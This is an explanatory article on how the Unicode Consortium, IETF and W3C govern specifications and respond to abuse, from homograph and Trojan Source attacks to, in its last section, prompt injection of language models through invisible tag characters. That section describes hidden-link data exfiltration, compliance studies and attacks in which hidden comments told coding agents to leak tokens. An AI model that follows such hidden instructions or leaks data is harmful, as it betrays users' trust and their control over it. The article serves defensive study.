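# How technical standards bodies can respond when their specifications become AI attack surfaces

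## What standards bodies control, and how AI systems expose their specifications

A specification is a published document that defines how independently built software must behave in order to work together. For example, an email sent from a phone opens on a laptop, even when different companies wrote the two mail programs, because both programs follow the same specifications. A standards body is an organisation that writes and maintains specifications by an agreed procedure. Three standards bodies maintain the specifications behind much of what people read on a screen. The Unicode Consortium assigns a number to every character, including emoji. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) defines how computers exchange data over the Internet. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) specifies much of what a browser does with a web page. Implementers are the people and companies who build software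 that follows these specifications.

Attackers also read specifications, and they sometimes use a feature in ways its designers never intended. For decades, standards bodies could mostly assume that text would go either to a person, who sees what the screen shows, or to a program that accepts a narrow set of commands. But a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and AI assistants, processes characters that no screen shows and may carry out a request in the middle of a document.

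### Requirements and conformance

The binding statements in a specification are called normative requirements, and software must satisfy all of them to claim conformance. The examples, explanations and advice around them are informative. Writers at the IETF mark the difference with a small set of words in capitals. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines these words. (RFC, for "Request for Comments", is the historical name of the IETF's numbered documents.) MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that an implementer may have valid reasons to ignore a rule in particular circumstances, but has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks something optional.

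Suppose the specification for a messaging program contains two rules: a client MUST stop resending an unanswered message after five attempts, and it SHOULD wait longer before each new attempt. A program that resends forever does not conform, whatever its developers' reasons. A program that waits two seconds every time may still conform if its developers know it will only run between two machines on a private network and have considered the consequences. Nobody checks whether they have, and outsiders can't tell a considered exception to a SHOULD from neglect, which is a weakness when the rule concerns security.

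Bradner anticipated some of this. He asked specification writers to use the strong words sparingly, where software must follow them to work together or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm. He also warned that ignoring a requirement can have very subtle security effects, and wanted writers to spell these out because most implementers will have missed the discussion that produced the rule.

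The Unicode Consortium also separates binding text from advice by document type. According to *Unicode Publications and Resources*, a Unicode Standard Annex is part of the Unicode Standard, which can require conformance to it. A Unicode Technical Standard is an independent specification, and a Unicode Technical Report is only informative. A program can therefore conform to the Unicode Standard while ignoring every Technical Standard and Technical Report. Whether a security rule is binding depends as much on which document the committee puts it in as on how the rule is worded.

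### Who decides

The Unicode Technical Committee (UTC) maintains the Unicode Standard. Under the Unicode Consortium's *Membership Levels*, a full member pays $50,000 a year for one vote on the committee, and a supporting member pays $20,000 for half a vote. Associate members take part without voting, and individuals, who pay $75, may join a meeting if the chair allows it. Formal votes are unusual. Under the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® Technical Group Procedures* (2024), the chair asks whether any voting delegate opposes a proposal. If none does, it passes; otherwise a weighted majority decides. The committee can mark a decision as a precedent, which only a two-thirds majority can overturn. Changing a stability policy (a promise to implementers that some property of the standard will not change) requires the unanimous agreement of the consortium's technical leadership. Outsiders may send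 in proposals where the committee provides a way to do so, but it has no duty to consider them. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) list five voting members in regular attendance that April: Adobe, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the University of California at Berkeley. They held 4.5 votes between them, and the quorum was 2.25, so any three could have made a binding decision. Several of them also build the operating systems and browsers that handle most people's text, which gives the committee more practical reach than its rules do.

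The IETF has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and by the IETF's own count more than 7,000 people take part each year, all as individuals, even if their employers pay for their time. Someone writes an Internet-Draft, a working group revises it, and the appointed technical leadership and the wider IETF must support the result before it becomes an RFC. Working groups decide by "rough consensus". Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that a group must address every technical objection but need not accommodate each one. It may agree that an objector has found a real shortcoming and still go ahead because fixing it would create bigger problems. The chair judges whether the group has properly addressed an objection, and participants can appeal. A hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus if the five have an unanswered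 objection. Five in favour and a hundred against might be, if the group has addressed every objection. Chairs sometimes gauge a room by asking each side to hum. Resnick wrote the document partly because he thought the IETF's practice had drifted towards counting supporters. The IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* working group is rewriting the rules, and in July 2026 it had a new version of the main process document in last call.

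W3C sits between the two. Its members are organisations, whose representatives work in groups alongside W3C staff and Invited Experts, who are brought in for their knowledge. *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (W3C, 2023) defines consensus as a substantial number supporting a decision and nobody sustaining an objection. If a group cannot reach consensus, the chair may record a decision over dissent or, as a last resort, call a vote in which each organisation has one vote. Any individual, member or not, may then file a Formal Objection. Under those 2023 rules, the staff have up to 90 days to settle the objection before they must start to form a Council, drawn from two elected boards, which upholds or overrules it. The Council should convene within 45 days and has another 45 before its chair must report a delay, so an objector can hold a question open for six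 months without anyone missing a deadline. W3C lists one case in which a Council upheld an objection to declaring obsolete the Vibration API, which lets a web page make a phone vibrate, so an objection can stop the retirement of a feature as well as its launch. W3C (2025) has since removed one stage from the standards process and added an early review of working groups' charters, partly to settle small problems before they turn into Formal Objections.

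None of the three can force anyone to update software. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do a thing for those who want to do it, and disclaims any attempt to mandate or police its use. Only those who claim to follow the standard are expected to do the thing as it describes. After a body publishes a change, the maintainers of shared code libraries have to implement it, application developers have to adopt the new library, and users have to install the result. Any of them may decline, or never hear of the change. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Technical Reports Development Process*, approved versions stay online and their contents never change, so a program can keep conforming to an old version long after the Consortium has published a correction.

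A standards body controls the wording that others can use to check a claim of conformance, and when that wording is published. The timing matters because, as Alvestrand observed, documents delivered a year after the core decisions are often far less useful than ones available when people decide. AI product developers have been making core decisions at a pace that few consensus procedures can match.

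### Text that a model can take for an instruction

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as numbers. When someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page, the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page's text into one sequence of tokens, which the model continues. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from other content. Google Chrome (2026) gives this as the reason models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dates the term to 2022. It describes developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's answer as if a robust boundary had separated the two.

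*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes an AI assistant that handles someone's email and receives a message telling it to forward mail. A human secretary would recognize the message as a strange letter from a stranger, but the model receives it as text in the same sequence as the owner's instructions.

The confusion of data with commands is an old problem, and Schneier counts it among the roots of many computer security problems. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and a careless program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database a command with a blank in it and supplying the surname separately, so that the database engine never interprets the surname as a command. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports David C's point that this solves the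 problem at its root, and that language models have no equivalent because they make no distinction between data and instructions. A developer can put a warning around untrusted text, but the model reads the warning and the text in the same way. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the NCSC's conclusion that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. Google Chrome agrees that nobody can guarantee safety inside a model, and points to repeatable attacks on systems that use state-of-the-art models. Standards bodies may therefore wait a long time if they rely on model makers to fix the problem.

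The potential damage grows with what the model can do. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a personal view from a participant, describes a hypothetical agent that uses its owner's credentials to book a restaurant table through a second agent at another company. Here, text from one organisation reaches a model that has credentials for somebody's account at another.

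Even careful human review of a document or tool is a poor safeguard here, because the reviewer does not see everything the model reads. Software converts stored characters into shapes on a screen and draws nothing for some of them, whereas a language model usually receives the stored characters directly. White letters on a white background are plain text to the model, and so is a comment in a page's code. Unicode also contains default ignorable characters, which software normally shows as nothing when it does not support them. These include the tag characters, invisible doubles of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, which an attacker can use to write hidden sentences. The Trojan Source attack of 2021 exploited a similar gap in program code, using characters that control the direction of writing to make the code look different to a reviewer from what the computer would process.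 In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, the tool description that the model receives can also differ from what the application shows its user.

### Where the fault lies, and what a body can do

When an attacker uses a specification against its users, the right response depends on where the fault lies. The fault may be in the design, in which case software is unsafe because it follows the specification. The original rules for email let a sender put any address in the "From" line, so a correct mail program would deliver a forgery that appeared to come from the recipient's bank. No developer can fix such a flaw alone, because a program that departs from the rules stops working with the others. The standards body has to change the specification and persuade everyone to adopt the new version.

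An ambiguous specification lets two careful implementers build systems that behave differently. If a specification for entry passes requires an expiry date but omits the order of day and month, one door may read 03/04/2026 as 3 April and another as 4 March. In late March, a visitor rejected by the second door could still get through the first. Attackers get past security filters in much the same way, when the filter interprets a message differently from the program behind it. A clarification is often enough to fix an ambiguity, but it can take a long time to arrive. Bradner wrote in 1997 that the key words used to state requirements "are often capitalized", which left readers unsure what a lower-case "must" meant. In 2017, the IETF published a short supplement by Barry Leiba clarifying that these words have their special meanings only when written in capitals.

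A feature that works as specified but serves another purpose is harder to deal with. For example, calendar programs let strangers send invitations that can appear in the recipient's calendar, and spammers use them to advertise. Any restriction also harms honest users who rely on the feature, and the harm grows the longer the feature has been in use. At the Unicode Technical Committee's April 2026 meeting, in a discussion of whether to alter how the standard treats two existing characters, Asmus Freytag said that the risks of a change, and the evidence needed to justify one, increase with every year that people have used a character. The minutes also record Peter Constable's view that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the change. Tag characters present the same difficulty because some flag emoji now depend on them.

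An implementation is faulty when a developer makes a mistake in implementing a sound specification. Schneier gives the example of a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a string of data so long that the computer treats part of it as commands. A mail program that never checks the length of a subject line might fail in this way. Its developer should issue a patch. The standards body has little to do unless several products contain the same mistake, in which case the specification's wording probably made the mistake easy to make.

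Prompt injection is hard to place in this scheme. An invisible character is behaving as specified, and the weakness is in the model, which none of the three bodies specifies. This is an argument for leaving the repair to the AI companies, who know their own products and can strip invisible characters before a model receives them. But many developers build on language models, and each would have to know of the danger and filter the same characters in the same way, without breaking the languages and emoji that need some of them. A common rule would spare developers that work if they read it. A standards body therefore has a good case for acting when a feature of its own specification hides the attack. The case is much weaker when the attack is in plain, visible English, which no rule about characters would catch.

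A body can choose among six kinds of response, and may use several at once:

- Guidance: publish advice about a risk without altering what conformance requires.
- Changed conformance rules: add, tighten or relax a normative requirement.
- Deprecation or prohibition: state formally that implementers should no longer use a feature, or must not.
- Review before release: ask specialists to look for security and privacy problems while the design can still change.
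- Coordinated repair: work with the finder and the main implementers so that fixes are ready when the flaw becomes public.
- Liaison with other bodies: settle jointly what no single body can fix in its own documents.

Standards bodies need to liaise because each works largely on its own specifications. The IETF accepts responsibility for every aspect of the protocols it takes on and, according to Alvestrand, does not try to control others. The Unicode Consortium works with the international committee responsible for character encoding, and Constable warned the April 2026 meeting that comments due from the committee's side in June could force late changes to Unicode in July. An AI agent that fetches a page over an IETF protocol, calls a W3C browser feature and reads Unicode text depends on all three bodies, and on whoever wrote the protocol that connects it to its tools.

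## Security guidance from Unicode: look-alike characters and Trojan Source

Guidance is the mildest response a standards body can make. The Unicode Consortium has relied on it against deceptive text since 2004, first for web addresses and later for program code.

### Look-alike letters in domain names

In July 2000, fraudsters registered paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, and tried to collect PayPal users' passwords. Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, count this among the earliest documented cases of a look-alike attack. It used only the basic Latin alphabet, and Unicode contains many more such pairs. The Cyrillic letter а and the Latin letter a, for example, have different code points but look the same in most fonts. In 2002, Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher described what they called the homograph attack. They had registered a copy of microsoft.com with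 Cyrillic letters in place of the c and the o. A report by Cover Pages (2005) on the Unicode Consortium's early advice includes a fake citibank.com, spelled with the Cyrillic letter that looks like a c.

Davis (2023), in *Source Code Handling*, dates the Consortium's work on the problem to 2004. It led to two documents. Unicode Technical Report #36 (UTR #36) explained the risks and offered advice, and Unicode Technical Standard #39 (UTS #39) defines checks that software can run. In the 2025 edition of UTS #39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), one check excludes obsolete, rare and invisible characters from names. Another flags a name that mixes scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic. A third finds out whether two names look alike by reducing each to a "skeleton" and comparing the skeletons. Suppose someone registers "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic а's. The software takes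 four steps:

1. It splits every accented letter into a plain letter and an accent. This name has none.
2. It deletes default ignorable characters, so an invisible character between two letters makes no difference to the result.
3. It replaces each remaining character with the one that represents its shape in the Consortium's data file. Both Cyrillic а's become Latin a's, while p, y and l represent themselves.
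4. It splits accented letters again, in case the third step produced any.

The resulting skeleton is "paypal". The genuine name has the same skeleton, so the two names are confusable even though their stored characters differ. Names containing Hebrew or Arabic letters need an extra first step, because their characters may appear on screen in a different order from the stored one. Davis gives the example of two variables, each made of the letter A, the Hebrew letter alef and the digit 1, that look identical but store the last two characters in opposite orders. Since 2023, the method has put characters into display order before comparing them, so it detects this pair too.

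The comparison only works if the software has a second name to compare. A domain registry can compare a requested name with those already registered, but a browser that encounters an unfamiliar name needs a list of famous names to compare it with. The comparison also gives only a yes or no, not a measure of how close the resemblance is. Latin and Cyrillic share so many shapes that the Consortium expects its tests to flag many legitimate names. A Cyrillic string that looks like "circle" is reasonable in an address ending in the Russian .рф but suspicious in one ending in .com, so software has to account for the context.

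A check for mixed scripts misses the word "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters. The data file also has gaps. Leroy (2023), in *Unicode Source Code Handling*, called it "subpar for many complex scripts". Comparing character shapes would not stop paypal-refunds.com either, because every letter in it is what it appears to be.

Davis reports that operating systems widely include checks based on the two documents. The details vary between products. The developer paultendo found that the Chromium browser, the Rust programming language and the Django web framework each prepare text differently before looking for confusable names.

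According to the Unicode Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report*, nobody has maintained UTR #36 since 2014, and its recommendations may be misleading or conflict with newer ones. The text is still online, and Boucher and Anderson cited it in a paper published in 2023. When a standards body responds by publishing security guidance, it runs the risk that implementers will still find the advice after the body no longer endorses it.

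### How Trojan Source works

Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into a form a computer can run. Before a project accepts a contribution, another programmer usually reads the code on a screen. In November 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, then both at the University of Cambridge, showed that the program a reviewer sees on the screen could differ from the one the compiler translates.

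English runs from left to right, and Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. Unicode stores all of them in reading order, and its Bidirectional Algorithm arranges lines that mix the two directions. The algorithm alone is not always enough, so Unicode includes invisible control characters that set the direction of a stretch of text. If a writer puts a right-to-left control before "abc" and a closing control after it, the screen shows "cba". Controls can also move a whole block, so that text stored as "abcdef" appears as "defabc". An attacker can nest these controls to make the characters in a line appear in almost any order.

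Most compilers reject stray control characters among a program's instructions but accept them in comments (notes for human readers) and strings (text that the program handles as data). The display algorithm ignores where a comment or string ends, so a control character inside a comment can change where the neighbouring instructions appear.

In one demonstration, a Python function seems to subtract 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. The word "return" looks like part of a comment, but Python executes it and exits the function before the subtraction, so the balance stays at 100. Boucher and Anderson used the same method to make a commented-out security check look active, and to make a comparison fail by extending a string over text that seemed to lie outside it.

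The attack worked in all twelve languages described in the 2023 version of the paper: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Only Solidity had a partial defence, and it missed the newer kind of control. The paper also describes pairs of functions whose names look the same, one with a Latin H and the other with the Cyrillic letter that resembles it. This second attack worked in ten of the languages, although Rust's compiler printed a warning and GNU's C and C++ compilers rejected the code.

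To check whether anyone had used the first method, Boucher and Anderson had GitHub search more than a billion code changes from 2021 for unclosed direction controls. The search found 7,444 changes, of which 98.8% were false positives, including badly formed strings in real right-to-left languages. Among the rest were a warning example in a security tool and some deliberately obscure JavaScript. Two organisations that had received the confidential report had also been testing the attack in public.

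### Disclosure and the vendors' answers

Boucher and Anderson sent their first reports on 25 July 2021 and gave the recipients 99 days to prepare. They eventually contacted nineteen companies and organisations, and nine committed to a patch. Five paid rewards averaging $2,246. Others dismissed the report or replied by citing legal policies. Recipients tended to close a report immediately if it didn't match a familiar kind of flaw, and they responded better when it named their product.

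On 9 September, the CERT Coordination Center, which helps vendors respond jointly to vulnerabilities, accepted the case and opened a private discussion board for them. On 18 October, MITRE issued two entries against the Unicode specification in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, one for text direction and one for look-alikes. Boucher and Anderson alerted the security teams of 21 operating systems the same day, and published on 1 November.

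Vendors disagreed about who should address the problem. GitHub, Bitbucket, GitLab and Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code began to make direction controls visible in the code they display, and the editor Emacs began to highlight suspicious uses. Rust's compiler now rejects direction controls typed directly into code, and GCC, GNU's compiler collection, warns about their misuse by default. The maintainers of LLVM, another compiler project, put the check in a separate tool because they worried it would slow compilation. The Java team called the problem a matter for editors. Python's security team decided the same, according to *pre-PEP*, a note to Python's developers on the day of publication.

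Some argued that compilers should be left alone because their job is to translate code, and that separate tools should check for suspicious style. Gathman (2021), in *Trojan Source Attacks*, agreed with another participant that calling compilers "impacted" misunderstood the issue, and proposed that editors colour unexpected characters. Boucher and Anderson answered that many C compilers already warn about gets, a notoriously unsafe function, and could just as reasonably warn about Trojan Source attacks. Their practical case is stronger, because code passes through many editors and review pages, and any one that lacks the fix can fool a reviewer. A compiler check covers everyone who builds the program with that compiler.

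### From a working group to UTS #55

The Unicode Consortium couldn't withdraw the controls, because people who mix Hebrew or Arabic with English need them and the Consortium never removes an encoded character. Leroy's account of its response begins with exchanges on Twitter in November 2021. On 5 January 2022, the Unicode Consortium (2022) proposed a group to write guidance on source code. The group formed in February and included people who design programming languages and build editors as well as Unicode specialists.

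*Status report of the source code working group for UTC #171* (Leroy and Davis, 2022) lists five goals. The first was to persuade MITRE to make the wording of the CVE entries more accurate. The others concerned guidance, changes to Unicode's own documents and data, and code that developers could reuse. The first changes to the standard came out in September 2022. The next month, Leroy, the group's vice-chair, reported to the committee that frequent meetings of a small, motivated group had worked well.

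The group recommended a proposed draft of a new standard, UTS #55, in November 2022. Honermann (2022) sent the draft to C++ specialists in December in *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS*, and the Consortium held two rounds of public comment, which closed in January and July 2023. The Consortium published UTS #55 in September 2023 and retired the group. Leroy called this record time for a new standard, but it was 22 months after the paper's release, and by then several of the main compilers and editors had already chosen their defences.

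The second version, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), gives different advice to readers in different jobs. It advises language designers to recognise the same line endings as editors. Under the 2011 version of C, for example, an unusual line-ending character starts a new line on screen but not for the compiler, so a safety check that appears to be on its own line can be part of the comment above it. It also advises designers to let programmers put invisible direction marks between the parts of an instruction, so that tools can correct how a line looks.

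Editors should lay out each name, string and comment as a separate unit, so that a control character inside one cannot reorder the surrounding text. They should also have an option to show invisible characters. Compilers and other checking tools should warn about confusable names. In the Consortium's example, a C program appears to set every cell of a table to zero but clears only a diagonal, because one of its loops uses a Cyrillic і in place of a Latin i. For review tools that show code as plain text and can't lay out units separately, UTS #55 contains a procedure that inserts direction marks into the code itself, so that it displays correctly wherever it appears.

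Boucher and Anderson (2023), in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, asked languages to forbid unclosed direction controls in comments and strings. But UTS #55 advises against prohibiting the controls, partly because deceptive code doesn't always need them. For example, an Ada loop over the Hebrew alphabet can appear to run from the first letter to the last when the stored order is the reverse and the loop never runs. A ban would miss this case, and a broad ban would also remove marks that can correct it. The two positions are closer in practice, since the procedure in UTS #55 reports an error when a string leaves a control open. Rust's outright rejection is stricter than the Consortium recommends.

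Like every Unicode Technical Standard, UTS #55 is optional, and an implementer who claims conformance need only meet the rules for the features named in the claim. The Consortium lists products that match its advice. Visual Studio and Visual Studio Code lay out code almost as the Consortium recommends, and Notepad uses the suggested symbols for some invisible characters. The Rust compiler warns about confusable names and unusual characters.

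These examples are weaker evidence of influence than they look. Leroy and Davis reported in April 2022, 17 months before UTS #55 came out, that Visual Studio already followed the display principles and that Visual Studio Code had just adopted them. Rust already had its look-alike warning when Boucher and Anderson ran their tests. Much of UTS #55 recorded good practice that some companies had already adopted, either on their own or while the group was still meeting.

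There are a few signs that the guidance has had an effect. The Consortium scheduled the new skeleton function for the October 2023 release of ICU, its software library, which Davis says is in all modern operating systems. Developers can call that function to run the check without reading UTS #55. *Unicode spec proposal for PL implementers* (Carneiro, 2023) suggested that the Lean language community adopt some of the draft's advice. Carbon's *Whitespace* commits that experimental language to rules based on the Unicode annex that UTS #55 recommends, though its designers had yet to settle the details.

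### Whether the attack exploits Unicode

The question of blame came up again in March 2026, when the Unicode mailing list discussed GlassWorm, a campaign that hid malware in invisible characters. A participant who signed only as Peter (2026) objected to a magazine's description of Trojan Source as an exploit of Unicode. In Peter's view, the attacker uses Unicode characters to exploit editing tools and human reviewers, which makes the attack a kind of social engineering.

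Boucher and Anderson repeated their experiments with a Chinese and an Israeli text standard and got the same results, so the weakness comes with any system that lets text run in both directions. The editor vim was safe from the start on some systems because it showed direction controls as code numbers. Unicode's rules also allowed editors to arrange source code by its structure, as Visual Studio did. Levine (2021), in *Source code that looks like completely different source code*, blamed the decision to use Unicode for code at all, comparing it to using a wrench as a hammer. But programmers who don't write in English need more than the basic Latin alphabet, at least in their comments and strings.

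The argument is less fair to editor developers. Many of the editors that displayed the false order were applying the Bidirectional Algorithm correctly. The safer arrangement was optional. Davis acknowledges that the earlier guidance was written for internationalisation experts and did not explicitly cover software development. The Consortium had published a default that was unsafe for code without warning the people most likely to use it there. Its 2022 revisions made the safer option more prominent.

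The term "social engineering" still fits attacks on some newer products. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a survey of threats to AI coding tools, includes a case in which a person approves an AI agent's request to run a command with administrator rights, but the command that runs differs from the one shown on the screen. The term doesn't fit an attack on a language model, because the model doesn't read from a display that could mislead it.

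GlassWorm also differs from Trojan Source in what a reviewer can see. Nitai Sasson pointed out in the same exchange that GlassWorm's invisible text does nothing until visible, rather suspicious code decodes it. A careful reviewer could notice that code, whereas a successful Trojan Source attack leaves a line that looks normal.

UTS #55 covers the display of a single variation selector, an invisible character that specifies a particular form of the character before it, but Peter conceded that it has no specific guidance on long runs of them. An editor that follows the advice draws an outline around the visible character and any attached selectors, so a thousand selectors after one letter could produce the same outline as one. Peter added that such runs are not a conformant use of Unicode, so an editor could flag them without disrupting people who write ordinary text.

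## Invisible Unicode characters as hidden instructions to language models

Trojan Source deceived the person reading the code. To mislead a language model, an attacker hides text from the person while the model still receives it. The best-known method uses the tag characters, 97 invisible characters that the Unicode Consortium added for labeling the language of plain text, a feature few people turned out to need.

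### From language labels to flags

In the 1990s, some designers of Internet protocols wanted plain text to carry a language label, so that a spell checker could pick the right dictionary. Web pages already did this with markup, but the designers thought markup too heavy for simple protocols. One proposal, connected with a protocol called ACAP, would have put the labels in byte sequences that UTF-8, the most common encoding of Unicode text, leaves unused. In *For v3*, a message to an IETF mailing list, Dürst (2014) called this a very bad idea and recalled that the Unicode Consortium proposed the tag characters as an alternative. The Consortium hinted that it didn't really recommend them by putting them in a remote part of its code space, where each takes four bytes and a full label could easily take 20.

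The IETF published the design in January 1999 as RFC 2482, *Language Tagging in Unicode Plain Text* (Whistler and Adams, 1999). It proposes invisible copies of the 94 printable ASCII characters and the space, plus one character to begin a language label and one to cancel it. To mark a passage as Japanese, a program would insert the starting character and then the invisible copies of j and a. Software that didn't understand the characters was to leave them unchanged, while software that did could remove them if it had no use for them. Whistler and Adams knew of no security issues, which was a fair judgement at the time, because a false label might at worst have made a program use the wrong dictionary.

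The tag characters entered the Unicode Standard in 2001. ACAP never spread far, and Dürst and his colleagues knew of no other IETF protocol that adopted the tags. The Consortium deprecated the characters in version 5.1 of the standard, in 2008. Two years later, the IETF moved RFC 2482 to Historic status through RFC 6082, *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters* (Whistler, Adams and colleagues, 2010). RFC 6082 describes language tagging as "an idea whose time never quite came" and says better methods have replaced it. Its security section predicts that any effect of the decision on Internet security should be positive.

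Neither decision removed the characters from any software. Programs written to the 1999 advice kept passing them through unchanged, and the characters stayed in the standard. Dürst noted in 2014 that at least some versions of PDF were stuck with the tags, and added that this "isn't our problem".

The Consortium then found another use for these characters. According to the Consortium, version 8.0 of Unicode (2015) restored all but two of them in anticipation of some new purpose, and version 9.0 (2016) restored the one that cancels a label. Only the character that begins a language label is still deprecated. In 2017, the flags of England, Scotland and Wales became emoji that use tag characters. The flag of Wales, for example, consists of a black flag followed by invisible letters that spell "gbwls" and the cancelling character. The Consortium has also drafted a wider scheme for customising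 emoji with tag characters, though it labels the draft a work in progress.

The danger would have existed without the new use, because deprecation had left the characters in circulation for models to encounter. But the new use made the simplest defence, deleting the whole block, more disruptive. Before 2017, a program could do this and lose almost nothing, but now it damages three flags.

### Why a model can read what a screen hides

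Tag characters are invisible because software treats them as default ignorable. In a text for public review, the Unicode Consortium explained why software should hide some unsupported characters but not others. If a program can't draw a Hindi letter, it should show a box so that readers know a character is there. But a joiner only changes how its neighbours connect and has no shape of its own, so a box would add a visible mark the writer didn't intend.

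The rule also let old programs correctly display text that contained newer invisible characters. The Consortium reserved ranges of numbers for future invisible characters and asked programs to ignore everything in those ranges. Browsers follow this advice. Firefox filters out default ignorable characters to avoid drawing boxes, according to a developer on Mozilla's bug tracker.

The Consortium considered security when it decided what software should display. *Characters that should be displayed?*, a query about how web pages should treat control characters, quotes version 6.3 of the standard, which says that uninterpreted control characters and private-use characters, whose meanings users agree on among themselves, should appear as a visible symbol "to avoid security problems". The standard exempted default ignorable characters, which made sense as long as programs did nothing with characters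 they didn't support.

A language model has no such rule. When its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, has no token for a rare character, it can use the character's bytes instead. The last byte of a tag character varies with the letter it copies, so hidden English reaches the model as something like a simple substitution cipher. Cisco attributes a similar explanation to the researcher Rich Harang. Models probably also encountered tag characters in their training data.

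The standard permits a "Show Hidden" mode that makes default ignorable characters visible, but only on request. Mark Liberman argued in the comments on Language Log's October 2024 post *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* that browsers would be safer if they displayed tag characters as gibberish. Several readers already saw gibberish in his test file because their browsers had guessed the wrong encoding.

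### The first attacks

On 11 January 2024, security researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT would follow instructions written in tag characters. According to *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace the Red, the pasted text looked ordinary but made ChatGPT call an image generator. A Twitter user soon found that Grok, Twitter's chatbot, was also affected. Cisco pointed out that people copy useful prompts from websites, so a victim could unknowingly paste in an attacker's instructions.

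Models could also write tag characters. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes answers with hidden characters inside links, which let attackers extract data as well as insert instructions. Suppose an AI assistant can read someone's email and an attacker gets it to add a link to its reply. The link looks normal, but its address contains an invisible copy of a private message. When the user clicks, the message goes to the attacker's server. Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with a company's email and documents. According to Language Log, which cited a report in The Hacker News of 27 August 2024, Microsoft had mitigated the threat.

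### How often models follow hidden text

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 trivia questions. Each question contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer, written in tag characters or in a binary code made from two other invisible characters. Graves tested each model with and without a tool for running Python code. Some prompts also contained hints that hidden text was present or an explanation of how to decode it.

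Without hints or the tool, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, the rate ranged from 0 to 11%. With both, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions written in tag characters every time, usually after writing a short program to decode them. GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions in tag characters but followed those in the binary code in about 70% of trials. An instruction that began "Ignore all previous instructions" worked less well than a plain request on Claude Opus 4 but better on Claude Sonnet 4.

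The highest rates show what a model can decode when told to. Graves put the hints in the developer's instructions, where an attacker who controls only a web page can't write. But an attacker who supplies a plugin or a tool description can place text close to those instructions, and Graves included the hinted tests with this kind of attacker in mind.

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, found much higher rates of compliance without any hints. They designed a tool to help teachers catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the reply. It adds an invisible request to the assignment, asking the model to remind the student to work honestly and to end its answer with a set phrase. They gave each model twelve trials, finishing by 31 July 2026. Claude models up to version 4, Gemini, Grok 4 Fast and the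 largest Qwen3 model produced the phrase every time. The latest GPT-5 models, Llama and the larger Mistral models never did. The published ratings combine these trials with outside reports, so they are only a rough guide to any one model.

On 5 August, Aiersilan and colleagues tested three newer models, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each followed the hidden request in all six trials. The researchers then added a visible instruction not to include any reminder or closing line. Gemini 3.6 Flash obeyed the visible instruction, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed the hidden request in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five. Telling the models to ignore instructions in the pasted text worked far better. Gemini 3.6 Flash then never followed the hidden request, and the other two each followed it once.

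Both studies included Claude models of the same generation, so the gap between their results is surprising. The difference between the requests may explain much of it. Graves's hidden text was an instruction to answer the user's question incorrectly, whereas the teachers' was a request for a harmless addition, in a message that the user had sent. A model has good reason to follow a harmless request from its user. These results show that hidden text reaches a model and can influence it, but they don't show how often a model would follow a stranger's hidden instruction to leak a password.

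Real attacks are better evidence for that question. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub. They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI systems, of which 43 were attacks on someone else's agent. One was in a bug report sent to Google's Gemini CLI project in July 2026. The hidden text addressed the project's AI agent by role and instructed it to copy an access token to a place where the token could leak.

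Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and the other four carried out none. In this part of the study, the researchers searched only HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that a browser doesn't display, so all 43 attacks used them. They say comments carry almost all the hidden text in these places. Their count would miss an attack written in tag characters, but no change to Unicode would have stopped the attacks they found.

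### Phishing and malware

Invisible characters can also help attackers who aren't targeting language models. In September 2026, Microsoft described a phishing campaign that used tag characters to get past email filters. The messages offered business loans, and the senders put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". Recipients saw the normal word, but a filter looking for that exact sequence of letters would miss it.

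Microsoft's engineers found the campaign by accident while searching email for hidden instructions to AI assistants. Their search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily total later peaked at 2.37 million. Volume collapsed every weekend and dropped sharply after 15 May. Microsoft links the choice of characters to the publicity they had received from AI security research, although spammers had used other invisible characters in this way for years.

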